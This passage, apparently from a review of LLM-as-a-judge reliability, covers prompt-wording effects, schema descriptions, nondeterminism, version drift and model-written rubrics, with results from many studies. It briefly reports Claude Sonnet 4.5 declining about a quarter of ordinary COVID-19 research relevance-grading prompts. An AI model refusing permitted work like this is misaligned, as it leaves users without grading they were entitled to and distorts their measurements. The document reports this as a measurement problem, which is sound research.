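Because each shift is squared, many small shifts count for much less than a few complete reversals. If a judge with no noise says "yes" to 90% of items under one wording and switches to "no" on 20% of all items under the other, its wording effect is −0.20. If a noisy judge instead says "yes" to every item with a probability of 0.9 under the first wording and 0.7 under the second, its share of "yes" verdicts also falls from 90% to 70%, but its wording effect is only −0.04.

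This also happened in practice when Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (software that lets a model work as an agent), which sent the items in batches of fifty and didn't let them set the temperature. Agreement across wordings on coherence fell from 0.792 to 0.560, and agreement on exact repeats fell from 0.998 to 0.684. The wording effect shrank to −0.124, although the judge had become less reliable in both respects. They therefore don't interpret results with a repeat agreement below 0.90, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task.

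### The effect on four tasks

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks:

| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges included | Average wording effect | Clearly beyond 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | −0.045 | No |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | −0.034 | No |

By the formula above, any difference between two wordings makes the expected effect negative, so showing that it isn't zero is not very informative. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead tested whether its magnitude was greater than 0.02, the smallest effect they considered important in practice. They admit that they chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

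The last column also depends on how the judges are counted. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model share much of their training, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence. All four tasks pass the 0.02 threshold when every judge is treated as independent, but only coherence and factuality pass when the judges are grouped by the company that trained them. The effect on the other two tasks may still be harmful, but these judges are too few and too closely related to establish its size.

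Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Among the Qwen3 judges, the mid-sized model was affected least on relevance and the largest was affected most. Judges differed most on coherence, where the effect ranged from −0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to −0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. But Gemini's repeat agreement was only 0.902, so some of its apparent stability may be noise.

### Why ratings from 1 to 5 change most

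When a judge is almost equally likely to give a 3 or a 4, a small shift in those likelihoods can change its rating. A shift of the same size often leaves a yes/no answer unchanged, because "yes" can become less likely and still be the more likely answer. To measure how much the number of possible ratings matters, Bellibatlu and colleagues converted the coherence ratings to two categories, high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3). The average effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074, so about three fifths of it came from the number of possible ratings, though a different cut-off would have given a different share. The remaining effect is still about 1.3 times the effect on factuality.

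Most of the coherence ratings that changed moved by a single point. If as many ratings rise as fall, the average hardly moves, so a change in wording can alter many ratings with little effect on a benchmark's final score. The changes matter more when a program uses individual ratings, for instance to reject every answer below 4.

The coherence templates describe only the ends of the scale, as "incoherent" and "very coherent". Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing the middle scores too made little difference on their tasks. Judges given descriptions of only scores 1 and 5 agreed with people, and with themselves on repeated runs, about as well as judges given descriptions of all five. The study didn't test different wordings of the same question, so fuller descriptions could still make scores more consistent across wordings.

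The judges were also least accurate on coherence. The best one matched the human rating exactly on 45.2% of texts, while a program that always answered 4 would have matched 34.8%. A judge that can't reliably tell a 3 from a 4 can easily switch between them when the question is reworded.

### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

JudgeSense assumes that they do. A program checked that the instructions in each of the 40 pairs request the same set of answers and don't reverse the answers' meaning, but no person or model independently assessed whether the instructions are equivalent. The factuality pair above seems equivalent. For preference, one template uses the word "better" and another uses "of higher quality", and a careful reader might judge a friendly but shallow answer differently depending on the wording.

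Weng and colleagues had three people compare each reworded policy with the original on six points, such as its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed. A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three found no difference on any point. The effect remained for three of the four main judges, at 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points above their own noise. For two of them, the most disruptive change was moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a separate section at the start. This change flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond its noise.

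Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. That is several times the effect of any rewording that kept the same meaning, so the paper's figures don't support its conclusion that judges react with "comparable strength" to rewording and to real changes of policy. The judges respond to both the meaning of the policy and its wording.

A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no effect beyond its own noise, but that noise was 6.3%, high enough to hide a small effect. A good result on one policy also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four main judges under the first policy and the most affected under a second.

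Sometimes the changes go mostly in one direction, which moves the average. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a note about a review committee, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mainly from safe to unsafe. A team that added a version number to its judge's prompt could see its agents' safety scores fall even though their behaviour hadn't changed.

### Judges that decline to answer

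The relevance passages in JudgeSense come from a collection of COVID-19 research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 249 of 1,000 relevance prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 declined about 5% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Missing verdicts like these depend on the subject and the judge, so they aren't random.

Another 168 of Sonnet's outputs were unreadable. A program that counts refusals as format failures would report a failure rate of 41.7%, but the rate among the 751 prompts that Sonnet attempted was 22.4%. The distinction matters because a clearer format instruction might fix the unreadable outputs but probably not the refusals.

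The wording can also affect whether the judge gives a readable answer. Sonnet's outputs were unreadable 32.7% of the time in one set of wordings and 12.2% in the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues had noted that two of the relevance templates don't clearly limit the reply to a single letter. JudgeSense counts an unreadable verdict as a disagreement and leaves out pairs with a refusal. Sonnet's agreement across wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on what it would have said in the refused cases. Its repeat agreement was only 0.789, so this is one of the 11 results that Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret.

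### How earlier versions of the benchmark failed

The first version of JudgeSense had nine judges. Eight of them answered A for every preference pair, and all nine did so for every relevance pair, so they appeared perfectly consistent. The judges may have favoured whichever candidate came first, or A may have been the better answer more often than chance. The results could not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a judge that always answers A gives the same answer under any wording, so the perfect scores did not measure sensitivity to wording. In the current version, each pair appears in both orders, and the typical judge picks A about half the time.

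The factuality results had the opposite problem. The template with reversed labels lowered agreement to about 63% for eight of the nine judges, and correcting for the reversal raised it to 100% for all eight. The paper had attributed the low figure partly to ambiguous statements and recommended against using it to choose a judge.

Bellibatlu and colleagues then rebuilt the benchmark and introduced a new fault. Their program alternated between correct and incorrect answers while assigning pairs of templates in a fixed rotation, so the template pair could reveal whether the answer was correct. With ten pairs, for example, the first would always get a correct answer and the second an incorrect one, because ten is even. In the same rebuild, some chatbot answers appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, so a judge that reasoned consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly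 half the preference items.

The team found these faults by checking how well a simple rule that ignores the items' meaning could score. No error message or summary statistic had revealed them. In the released version, always choosing A gets 50% on both comparison tasks, choosing the longer candidate gets 48% on relevance and 51% on preference, and choosing the passage with more words from the search gets 54% on relevance.

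Even a sound dataset can give misleading results if the judges are too similar. In an interim version of their study, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested three Anthropic models and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. They withdrew the claim after testing 25 judges and finding that the two mattered about equally.

### Is rigid answer matching to blame?

Some researchers doubt that wording matters as much as earlier studies suggested. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same benchmark questions in 12 prompt templates. They graded the answers with the usual automatic methods and then with a language-model judge.

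On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the automatic method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge read the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates and may be a misprint for 1.7. The ranking of four open models also varied less between templates with the judge, with an average correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.30 for the automatic method.

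The problem came from automatic grading methods that rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. For competition maths, where the program could match equal expressions that were written differently, the rankings were as stable as with the judge.

The average can also stay stable while results on individual questions change. People checked a sample of the answers, and for 73% of the questions all 12 templates led to the same result, either all correct or all wrong. For the other 27%, at least one template led to a different result.

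Weng and colleagues accept much of the objection, so they use only rewordings that people have certified and subtract the judge's own noise. They also point out that Hua and colleagues reworded the question to the model under test, and the correct answer stayed fixed, while in a grading pipeline the reworded text may be the policy or rubric that determines which verdict is correct. A judge that recognises the same answer in 12 different forms may still change its verdict when its instructions change.

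Rigid matching can't explain most of the JudgeSense results either, because the judges had to reply with a single word, letter or digit, and many did so every time. But it does explain part of the apparent change in Sonnet's relevance verdicts, because how often the parser could read the output also changed.

### Names and descriptions inside the schema

A schema contains words too, and providers may pass them to the model. Besides its name, a field can have a description, as in this version of the one from the boiling-water example:

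```json
"criteria_met": {
  "type": "boolean",
  "description": "True if the answer says that air pressure is lower on a mountain."
}
```

Suppose a developer writes this description for the first criterion and then reuses the schema for the second, which is about vapour pressure. The reply being graded mentions lower air pressure but not vapour pressure, so the correct value is false under the prompt and true under the description. Either value passes the schema check.

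Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested a conflict of this kind. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories with invented names such as "tomil" and "varek", so they had to rely on the definitions. The system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) contained the right definitions. In one condition, the schema's description attached each definition to the wrong category. These are the results with the models' reasoning modes off:

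| Model | Accuracy with the prompt's definitions only | Accuracy with wrong definitions in the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 93.8% |

Guessing would get 25%, so Haiku's 7.1% means it was mostly following the wrong definitions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 almost ignored them, but they also scored 11 to 13 points lower when the right definitions were only in the schema. So a developer can't assume that a model will follow a description, or that it will ignore one. Lin deliberately mixed up all the definitions, so an outdated description in a real schema would usually do less damage.

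Lin also added a required reasoning field before the label, which raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points wherever there was room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 81.7% to 99.2%, even with its reasoning mode on. This is further evidence for putting the explanation before the label, including when the grader is a reasoning model.

Renaming a field can also change a model's accuracy. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) had seven small open models solve school maths problems in JSON with an enforced schema. Le named the field for the working either "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The longer name raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%.

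In that comparison, the enforced schema used the longer name, but the prompt still called the field "steps". When both used the longer name, the Llama model scored 68.5%, its best result. The mismatch may have caused the Llama model's loss, but Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher with the mismatch than without it. The longer name raised another model's score by 6 points at temperature 0 and lowered it by 13 at temperature 0.8.

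Neither experiment involved grading, and a short name like `criteria_met` gives a judge far less instruction than Le's long one. Still, an evaluator who renames a field or edits its description has changed the judge's instructions and can't assume that old and new scores are comparable. To keep the prompt and the schema from conflicting, Lin recommends generating both from a single copy of each definition.

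## Repeated runs and new versions of the same judge

A judge's verdicts can change even if nobody edits its prompt or schema. The judge may give different grades to identical requests, and a new version from the provider may be stricter or more lenient.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same output, but with hosted models it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) identifies rounding as the underlying cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

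A provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't control. The resulting differences in probability are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

Thinking Machines sent one request to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". If a judge writes its explanation before its verdict, a small difference like this could change the rest of the explanation and then the verdict.

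The company also wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then matched, though in a separate speed test the software took 42 seconds instead of 26. Evaluators who run an open model themselves can use such software, but customers of a hosted judge depend on the provider to use it.

Setting the temperature to zero still removes most of the variation between repeated runs. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

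### Ten identical runs

Ayyagari's main study measured how much the remaining variation matters. Ten candidate models answered the prompts of three benchmarks once. Four judges then graded these stored answers at temperature zero, using the enforced schema that had solved the pilot's parse failures. Each judge repeated the grading ten times on the same answers, so any change had to come from the judging. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer and chose the better one or declared a tie. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer from 1 to 10.

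The principal judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made 5,000 comparisons in each Arena-Hard run. Any two runs disagreed on 4.94% of them on average, or about 247 verdicts. Most comparisons never changed at all. The judge wavered at least once on 12.5% of them, and on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time:

0.125 × 0.396 ≈ 0.0495

Ten runs form 45 pairs. If the judge picks the candidate's answer in nine runs and the reference in one, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20%. A split of seven to three gives 21 pairs, or 47%. An average of 39.6% therefore means the judge was often close to undecided on these comparisons. Only 26% of them split nine to one.

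The judges differed greatly in how often they wavered:

| Judge | Disagreement between runs, Arena-Hard | Disagreement between runs, AlpacaEval 2 | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Run not completed | 7.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 8.33 |

Haiku may be less consistent than it looks. Ayyagari did not disable caching, so the service may sometimes have returned a stored reply instead of running the judge again. Gemini ran with the minimum reasoning budget, as in the pilot, and its rate might be higher or lower with a normal one. Still, disagreement of a few percent is not unusual. Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 judges five times at temperature zero with three prompts, and the lowest agreement between runs was 95.54%.

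### What the variation does to a ranking

The changes in Gemini's verdicts largely cancelled out in the averages. Gemini ranked the same model first, and the same models in the top three and top five, in all ten runs on both comparison benchmarks. No candidate went from beating the reference model to losing to it. Someone using either benchmark to find the strongest few models would have reached the same conclusion from any run.

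Models with almost equal scores did swap ranks between runs. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and with Gemini as the judge, their order reversed in four of the ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of run pairs. Haiku changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, but its top five still differed in at least 36% of run pairs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

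But repeating the runs would not settle most of these close rankings. Ayyagari repeatedly drew a random sample of the prompts, picked one run for each and recalculated the ranking. A pair of neighbouring models counted as unresolved if the same model came out ahead in fewer than 95% of the samples. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were unresolved. Six were still unresolved after averaging the ten verdicts for each comparison, which removes nearly all the judge's variation. Across all judges and both benchmarks, the judge's variation never added more than one unresolved pair. So an evaluator trying to separate two close models should usually add prompts before adding runs.

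Repeating a run also doesn't correct a judge that keeps making the same mistake. *LifeSearch* (2026) compared 11 judge configurations with 402 human verdicts on rubric criteria. Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning gave the same verdict in all three runs for 99.0% of the criteria, but its accuracy was only 75.62%. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points for any configuration. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), having a small Qwen3 judge vote five times on each item of a difficult test raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

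### When a new version replaces the judge

Random changes between runs can cancel out, but a new version of the judge may move many verdicts in the same direction. This is one form of *label drift*, in which the meaning of a verdict label changes, or the judge gives it more or less readily, while the graded answers stay the same.

Ayyagari's judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which ordered about 5 of the 45 pairs of models differently on Arena-Hard. Part of that could be ordinary variation, since the reported rank correlations imply that two runs of the same version disagreed on about 2 pairs. The average MT-Bench score also fell from 8.33 to 7.64 between the two versions.

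Switching to a judge from another company had a larger effect. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on about 8 pairs, and Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 on about 13. A length limit had cut off roughly 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have treated those differently. Gemini's average MT-Bench score was 9.58, almost two points above Sonnet 4.6's. A team that replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Gemini would see its model's score rise by nearly a fifth of the scale, even if the model had not changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that judges disagreed with each other more than with themselves. At a temperature of 1, a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time and with other judges 76% of the time.

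Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured five changes of version on 977 Portuguese exam essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. The parser could read every judge's output, and the average score moved each time:

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
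| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sonnet 4.6 was stricter than Sonnet 4.5 here too, which fits the fall in Ayyagari's MT-Bench scores. But Sonnet 4.5 was more lenient than Sonnet 4, so an evaluator can't assume newer versions are stricter. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, the second group would appear to write much worse.

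With a hosted judge, it is hard to tell whether the model or the provider's software has changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by testing fixed copies of open models. Qwen 3.6 scored research proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, but nothing else in its output looked wrong. The JSON was readable, the explanations were specific to each proposal, and when the judge only had to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. On 48 code reviews, its scores still distinguished good work from bad.

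These failures need different responses. If a new judge is half a point stricter on every answer, the evaluator can add half a point to its scores. If it ranks the answers differently, no conversion of the old scores will reproduce the new ones, because two answers with the same old score may now have different scores. Zhang and Yang recommend re-scoring the old answers in that case. A judge that gives almost every answer to a task the same score is no use for that task.

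Yang and colleagues tested four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model as judges and found no statistically significant change in accuracy from one release to the next. However, two equally accurate judges can still make mistakes on different answers.

### What a fixed snapshot solves

Many providers offer a model both under a general name, which they can later redirect to a newer version, and as a *snapshot*, a fixed, dated version. Requesting the snapshot prevents the provider from switching versions without the evaluator's knowledge. Results can still vary between runs, and the provider can still change the software or hardware that runs the model. Ayyagari requested the judges by their general names and checked that the service reported the same version throughout, which can reveal a switch only after it has happened.

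A snapshot is also available only until the provider retires it. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older model during the study. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored all the Portuguese essays but before it had scored any English ones, so the study has only its Portuguese results. Once a model is retired, the evaluator can keep its old verdicts but can't use it to grade new answers. Downloading an open model avoids this, provided the evaluator also keeps the software that runs it.

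Both withdrawals were easy to notice because the service refused further requests. Well-documented cases of a deployed judge silently changing its grading are much harder to find. Sunkavalli looked for such changes by having every judge score the same 12 essays at intervals, and found the withdrawal but no silent change. However, these checks covered only a short period, and a team that never re-grades old answers would be unlikely to notice a change, so it is unknown how often silent changes happen.

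### Re-grading stored answers

Suppose a judge passes 120 of 200 stored answers from a team's current model, or 60%. The provider then retires that judge, and its replacement passes 134 of the same answers, or 67%. The team later tests a new model on the same questions, and the new judge passes 71% of the new model's answers. The team's chart shows a rise from 60% to 71%, but 7 of those 11 points may come from the change of judge. Under the new judge, the pass rate rose 4 points, from 67% to 71%.

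The team should also compare the individual verdicts, because the totals can hide many changes:

| | New judge passes | New judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge passed | 104 | 16 | 120 |
| Old judge failed | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

In this case the judges disagree on 46 answers, or 23%, although the pass rate moved by only 7 points. Running each judge twice would show how much of this disagreement is ordinary variation. If the team uses the 7 points to correct results on other questions, more disagreements make that correction less certain. With 46 disagreements, the 95% margin of error is about 6.6 points either way. If the new judge had only turned 14 fails into passes, the margin would be about 3.5 points.

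The change of judge may not affect both models' answers equally, so subtracting 7 points from the new model's score may not correct for it. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. If the old judge is still available, the team should have both judges grade both models' answers. This measures how far the judges differ, but the team needs human grades to tell which judge is right.

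The number of stored answers needed depends on the size of the change the audit has to detect. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. A pass/fail verdict carries less information than a score on a long scale, so auditing a judge that gives only pass/fail verdicts will generally require more stored answers.

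*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turned re-grading into a continuous check for products whose answers a judge scores every day. The judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Changes to the product can't affect these answers, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge. Li tested the method by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through simulated streams of answers. With 200 fixed answers, the check detected the switch in all 60 streams on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another.

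Checking too often can produce false alarms. When Li applied an ordinary 5% significance test after every new score, it raised an alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, because each test was another chance of a false alarm. Li's method, which allows for repeated looks at the data, raised one in 3%. A team without such a method can re-grade its stored answers at a few planned times, such as before each release.

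## Rubrics written by models compared with rubrics written by people

Even a consistent judge will grade badly if its rubric leaves out what matters. Language models now write many of these rubrics, and *RubricBench* (2026) is the most direct test of how well they do it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, then had judges pick the better answer using rubrics from different sources.

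### The same judge with different rubrics

The pairs come from existing collections of human preferences and cover chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs that were difficult in at least one of three ways: the request had several requirements, some of them unstated; the worse answer could look better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident; or judge models made two or more reasoning errors when they compared the answers.

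Two annotators then wrote separate lists of yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. The annotators included requirements that the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six criteria.

Each judge chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric. The figures are percentages of pairs on which the judge agreed with the human choice.

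| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

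Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below the 50% that guessing would get, presumably because the worse answer so often looked better. GPT-5.1 gained 3.1 points with its own rubric and 31.4 with the human one. The no-rubric condition also used different judging instructions, so the fairest comparison is between the two kinds of rubric, which the judge applied in the same way.

People also had trouble with model-written rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human graders chose the better answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini scored 83% with the human-written rubrics and 54% with its own. Since the same graders did well with the human-written rubrics, this is good evidence that the model-written rubrics caused the low scores.

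Extra computation didn't help. When GPT-4o mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many it sampled. Two rounds of revision moved Gemini from 58.0% to 58.2%. It reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

### Missing criteria and unmatched criteria

To find out what was wrong with the model-written rubrics, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the human ones criterion by criterion, using two measures:

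- recall = human criteria that the model's rubric also contains / all human criteria
- unmatched share = model criteria with no human counterpart / all model criteria

Suppose a model writes four criteria for the boiling-water question: the answer should say that air pressure is lower on a mountain, give the boiling point at some particular height, use plain language and stay under 100 words. The human rubric has two criteria, one about air pressure and one about vapour pressure. The model's rubric includes only the one about air pressure, so its recall is 50%. Its other three criteria have no counterpart in the human rubric, so its unmatched share is 75%. The short reply about thinner air, which earned 1 point out of 3 under the human rubric, would meet three of the model's four criteria.

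Across five methods of generating rubrics, recall ranged from 26.3% to 53.8% and the unmatched share from 54.1% to 76.2%. The method with the highest recall starts from general criteria that people have written. Having experts review a model's rubric may not fix low recall, because a reviewer can reject a bad criterion on sight but has to think of a missing one.

The paper calls the unmatched share a "hallucination rate", which is too harsh. A criterion that isn't in the human rubric can still be useful, such as the one about the boiling point at a particular height. The matching rule is also strict, since a criterion broader than its human counterpart counts as unmatched. A language model did the matching, and people agreed with its results on 79% of 200 sampled criteria.

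Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (essential). It rated 17.9% of the model-written criteria irrelevant, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones. Most of the unmatched criteria were therefore probably at least somewhat relevant, and the missing criteria may have done more harm.

Two more studies give reasons not to treat the human rubric as a complete standard. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) reports a method that produced rubrics less similar to the human ones than direct prompting did, but picked the better answer more often. According to *FinAutoRubric* (2026), the expert rubrics in one finance benchmark list many facts that the questions don't ask for.

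### An impossible request

One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries and wanted it to "handle all the cases". That isn't realistic, so the human-written rubric required the answer to say so, state which queries it supported, and provide code for those.

The model's rubric made "all the cases" a requirement. It also required a particular code library and design pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned. One answer was a simple converter that claimed to handle everything. The other explained that a complete converter wasn't feasible and covered a limited set of queries. This second, honest answer won under the human rubric but lost under the model's, which marked it down as incomplete.

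The example may be less clear-cut than it sounds. The paper reuses the same request to illustrate judges' mistakes, but this time it describes one answer as failing to compile and the other as leaving its conversion logic as comments. If these are the same two answers, neither contained the functional code that the paper first said the honest one had.

In a second example of this pattern, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic. Under the model's rubric, an answer that assumed 3% therefore beat one that asked for the rate.

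In both cases the model turned the request into a list of things to deliver without checking whether the request made sense. This is most harmful on safety questions, where the right answer may be a refusal. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of the safety pairs with its own rubrics and 91.3% with the human ones, though there are only about 80 pairs.

### Does the gap exist outside this benchmark?

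Judge models' reasoning errors were one reason for including a pair in the benchmark, so low scores for model judges are partly built in. The gap of 22 to 28 points therefore can't be taken as the usual drop in score from using a model-written rubric.

Model-written rubrics do better on other collections. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write rubrics for nine sets of answer pairs, and the better answer got the higher score 70.1% of the time on average. They then improved the rubrics by having the same model, in separate steps, write a bad answer that met every criterion, confirm that it was bad, and revise the rubric so that the answer failed. In one example, an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but put it in Asia got full marks under a rubric that checked only the capital.

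Repeating this for up to seven rounds raised the average to 77.1%. Searching for weaknesses without writing out a bad answer raised it only to 71.7%. This difference may explain why revision failed in RubricBench, where the model had no bad answer to learn from. These nine sets have no human rubrics, though, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap between model and human rubrics would remain.

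The gap between model-written and human-written rubrics is much smaller on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The best method in *From Cases to Criteria* trails human rubrics by 4.05 points there, compared with 21.77 on RubricBench. But even grading with the human rubrics identified the better HealthBench answer only about 56% of the time, which leaves little room for a gap.

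### Results with later models

A newer judge using its own rubrics still scored well below an older judge using human rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, June 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% on RubricBench with no rubric and 60.3% with its own. The older gpt-oss-120b scored 83.1% with human rubrics.

Sun and colleagues nearly matched that figure without human rubrics by showing a model two answers, one of which people had preferred, and asking which criteria would tell them apart. A model given only the request tends to list qualities that most decent answers share, such as clarity and completeness. They repeated this comparison for about 36,600 requests, pooled the criteria, and trained a small program to pick and weight up to six of them for each new request. With these criteria, gpt-oss-120b scored 82.8%, compared with 59.0% with its own rubrics.

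The training pairs come from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test sets, but the model-written criteria may still reflect the tastes of the people who rated HelpSteer3, and so may do better on RubricBench than elsewhere. On safety, they remained well behind the human rubrics, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

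GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, wrote much more complete rubrics for a different kind of task. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, gave it the documents for business reviews like those lawyers carry out before a deal. With a single call per task, it recovered about 78% of the criteria that experts had written, compared with 26% to 54% in RubricBench. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the documents supplied much of the detail and the matching rule was different. The same model also decided which criteria matched, with no human check, and the test covered only four tasks.

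A more elaborate system produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, which together covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. Searching the documents from a new starting point, such as each contract clause, had added 6 to 10 points of recall, while asking for more criteria of the same kind had added at most 1.5.

Grading with 400 criteria is impractical, so the system had to select some of them. Its top 60 covered only 34.9% of the expert criteria, although the best possible 60 would have covered as many as the full list did. The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others in the list, so it tended to pick the same requirement repeatedly. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that selection is the main difficulty, but that may apply mostly to their own ranking method, since the single call had no ranking step and covered far more of the expert criteria.

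### Judges that misapply a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, most of the judges in RubricBench disagreed with the human choice on 15% to 18% of pairs. Some pairs are close calls, and human graders got 8% of their sample wrong. But some of the judges' mistakes were obvious. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that the second answer didn't provide one and chose it anyway for its better explanation. Another rubric required a real NFL quarterback. The judge picked an answer with a fictional player because it met four of the five criteria.

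A program that adds up separate verdicts for each criterion would prevent the first mistake but repeat the second, unless the rubric marked some criteria as compulsory.

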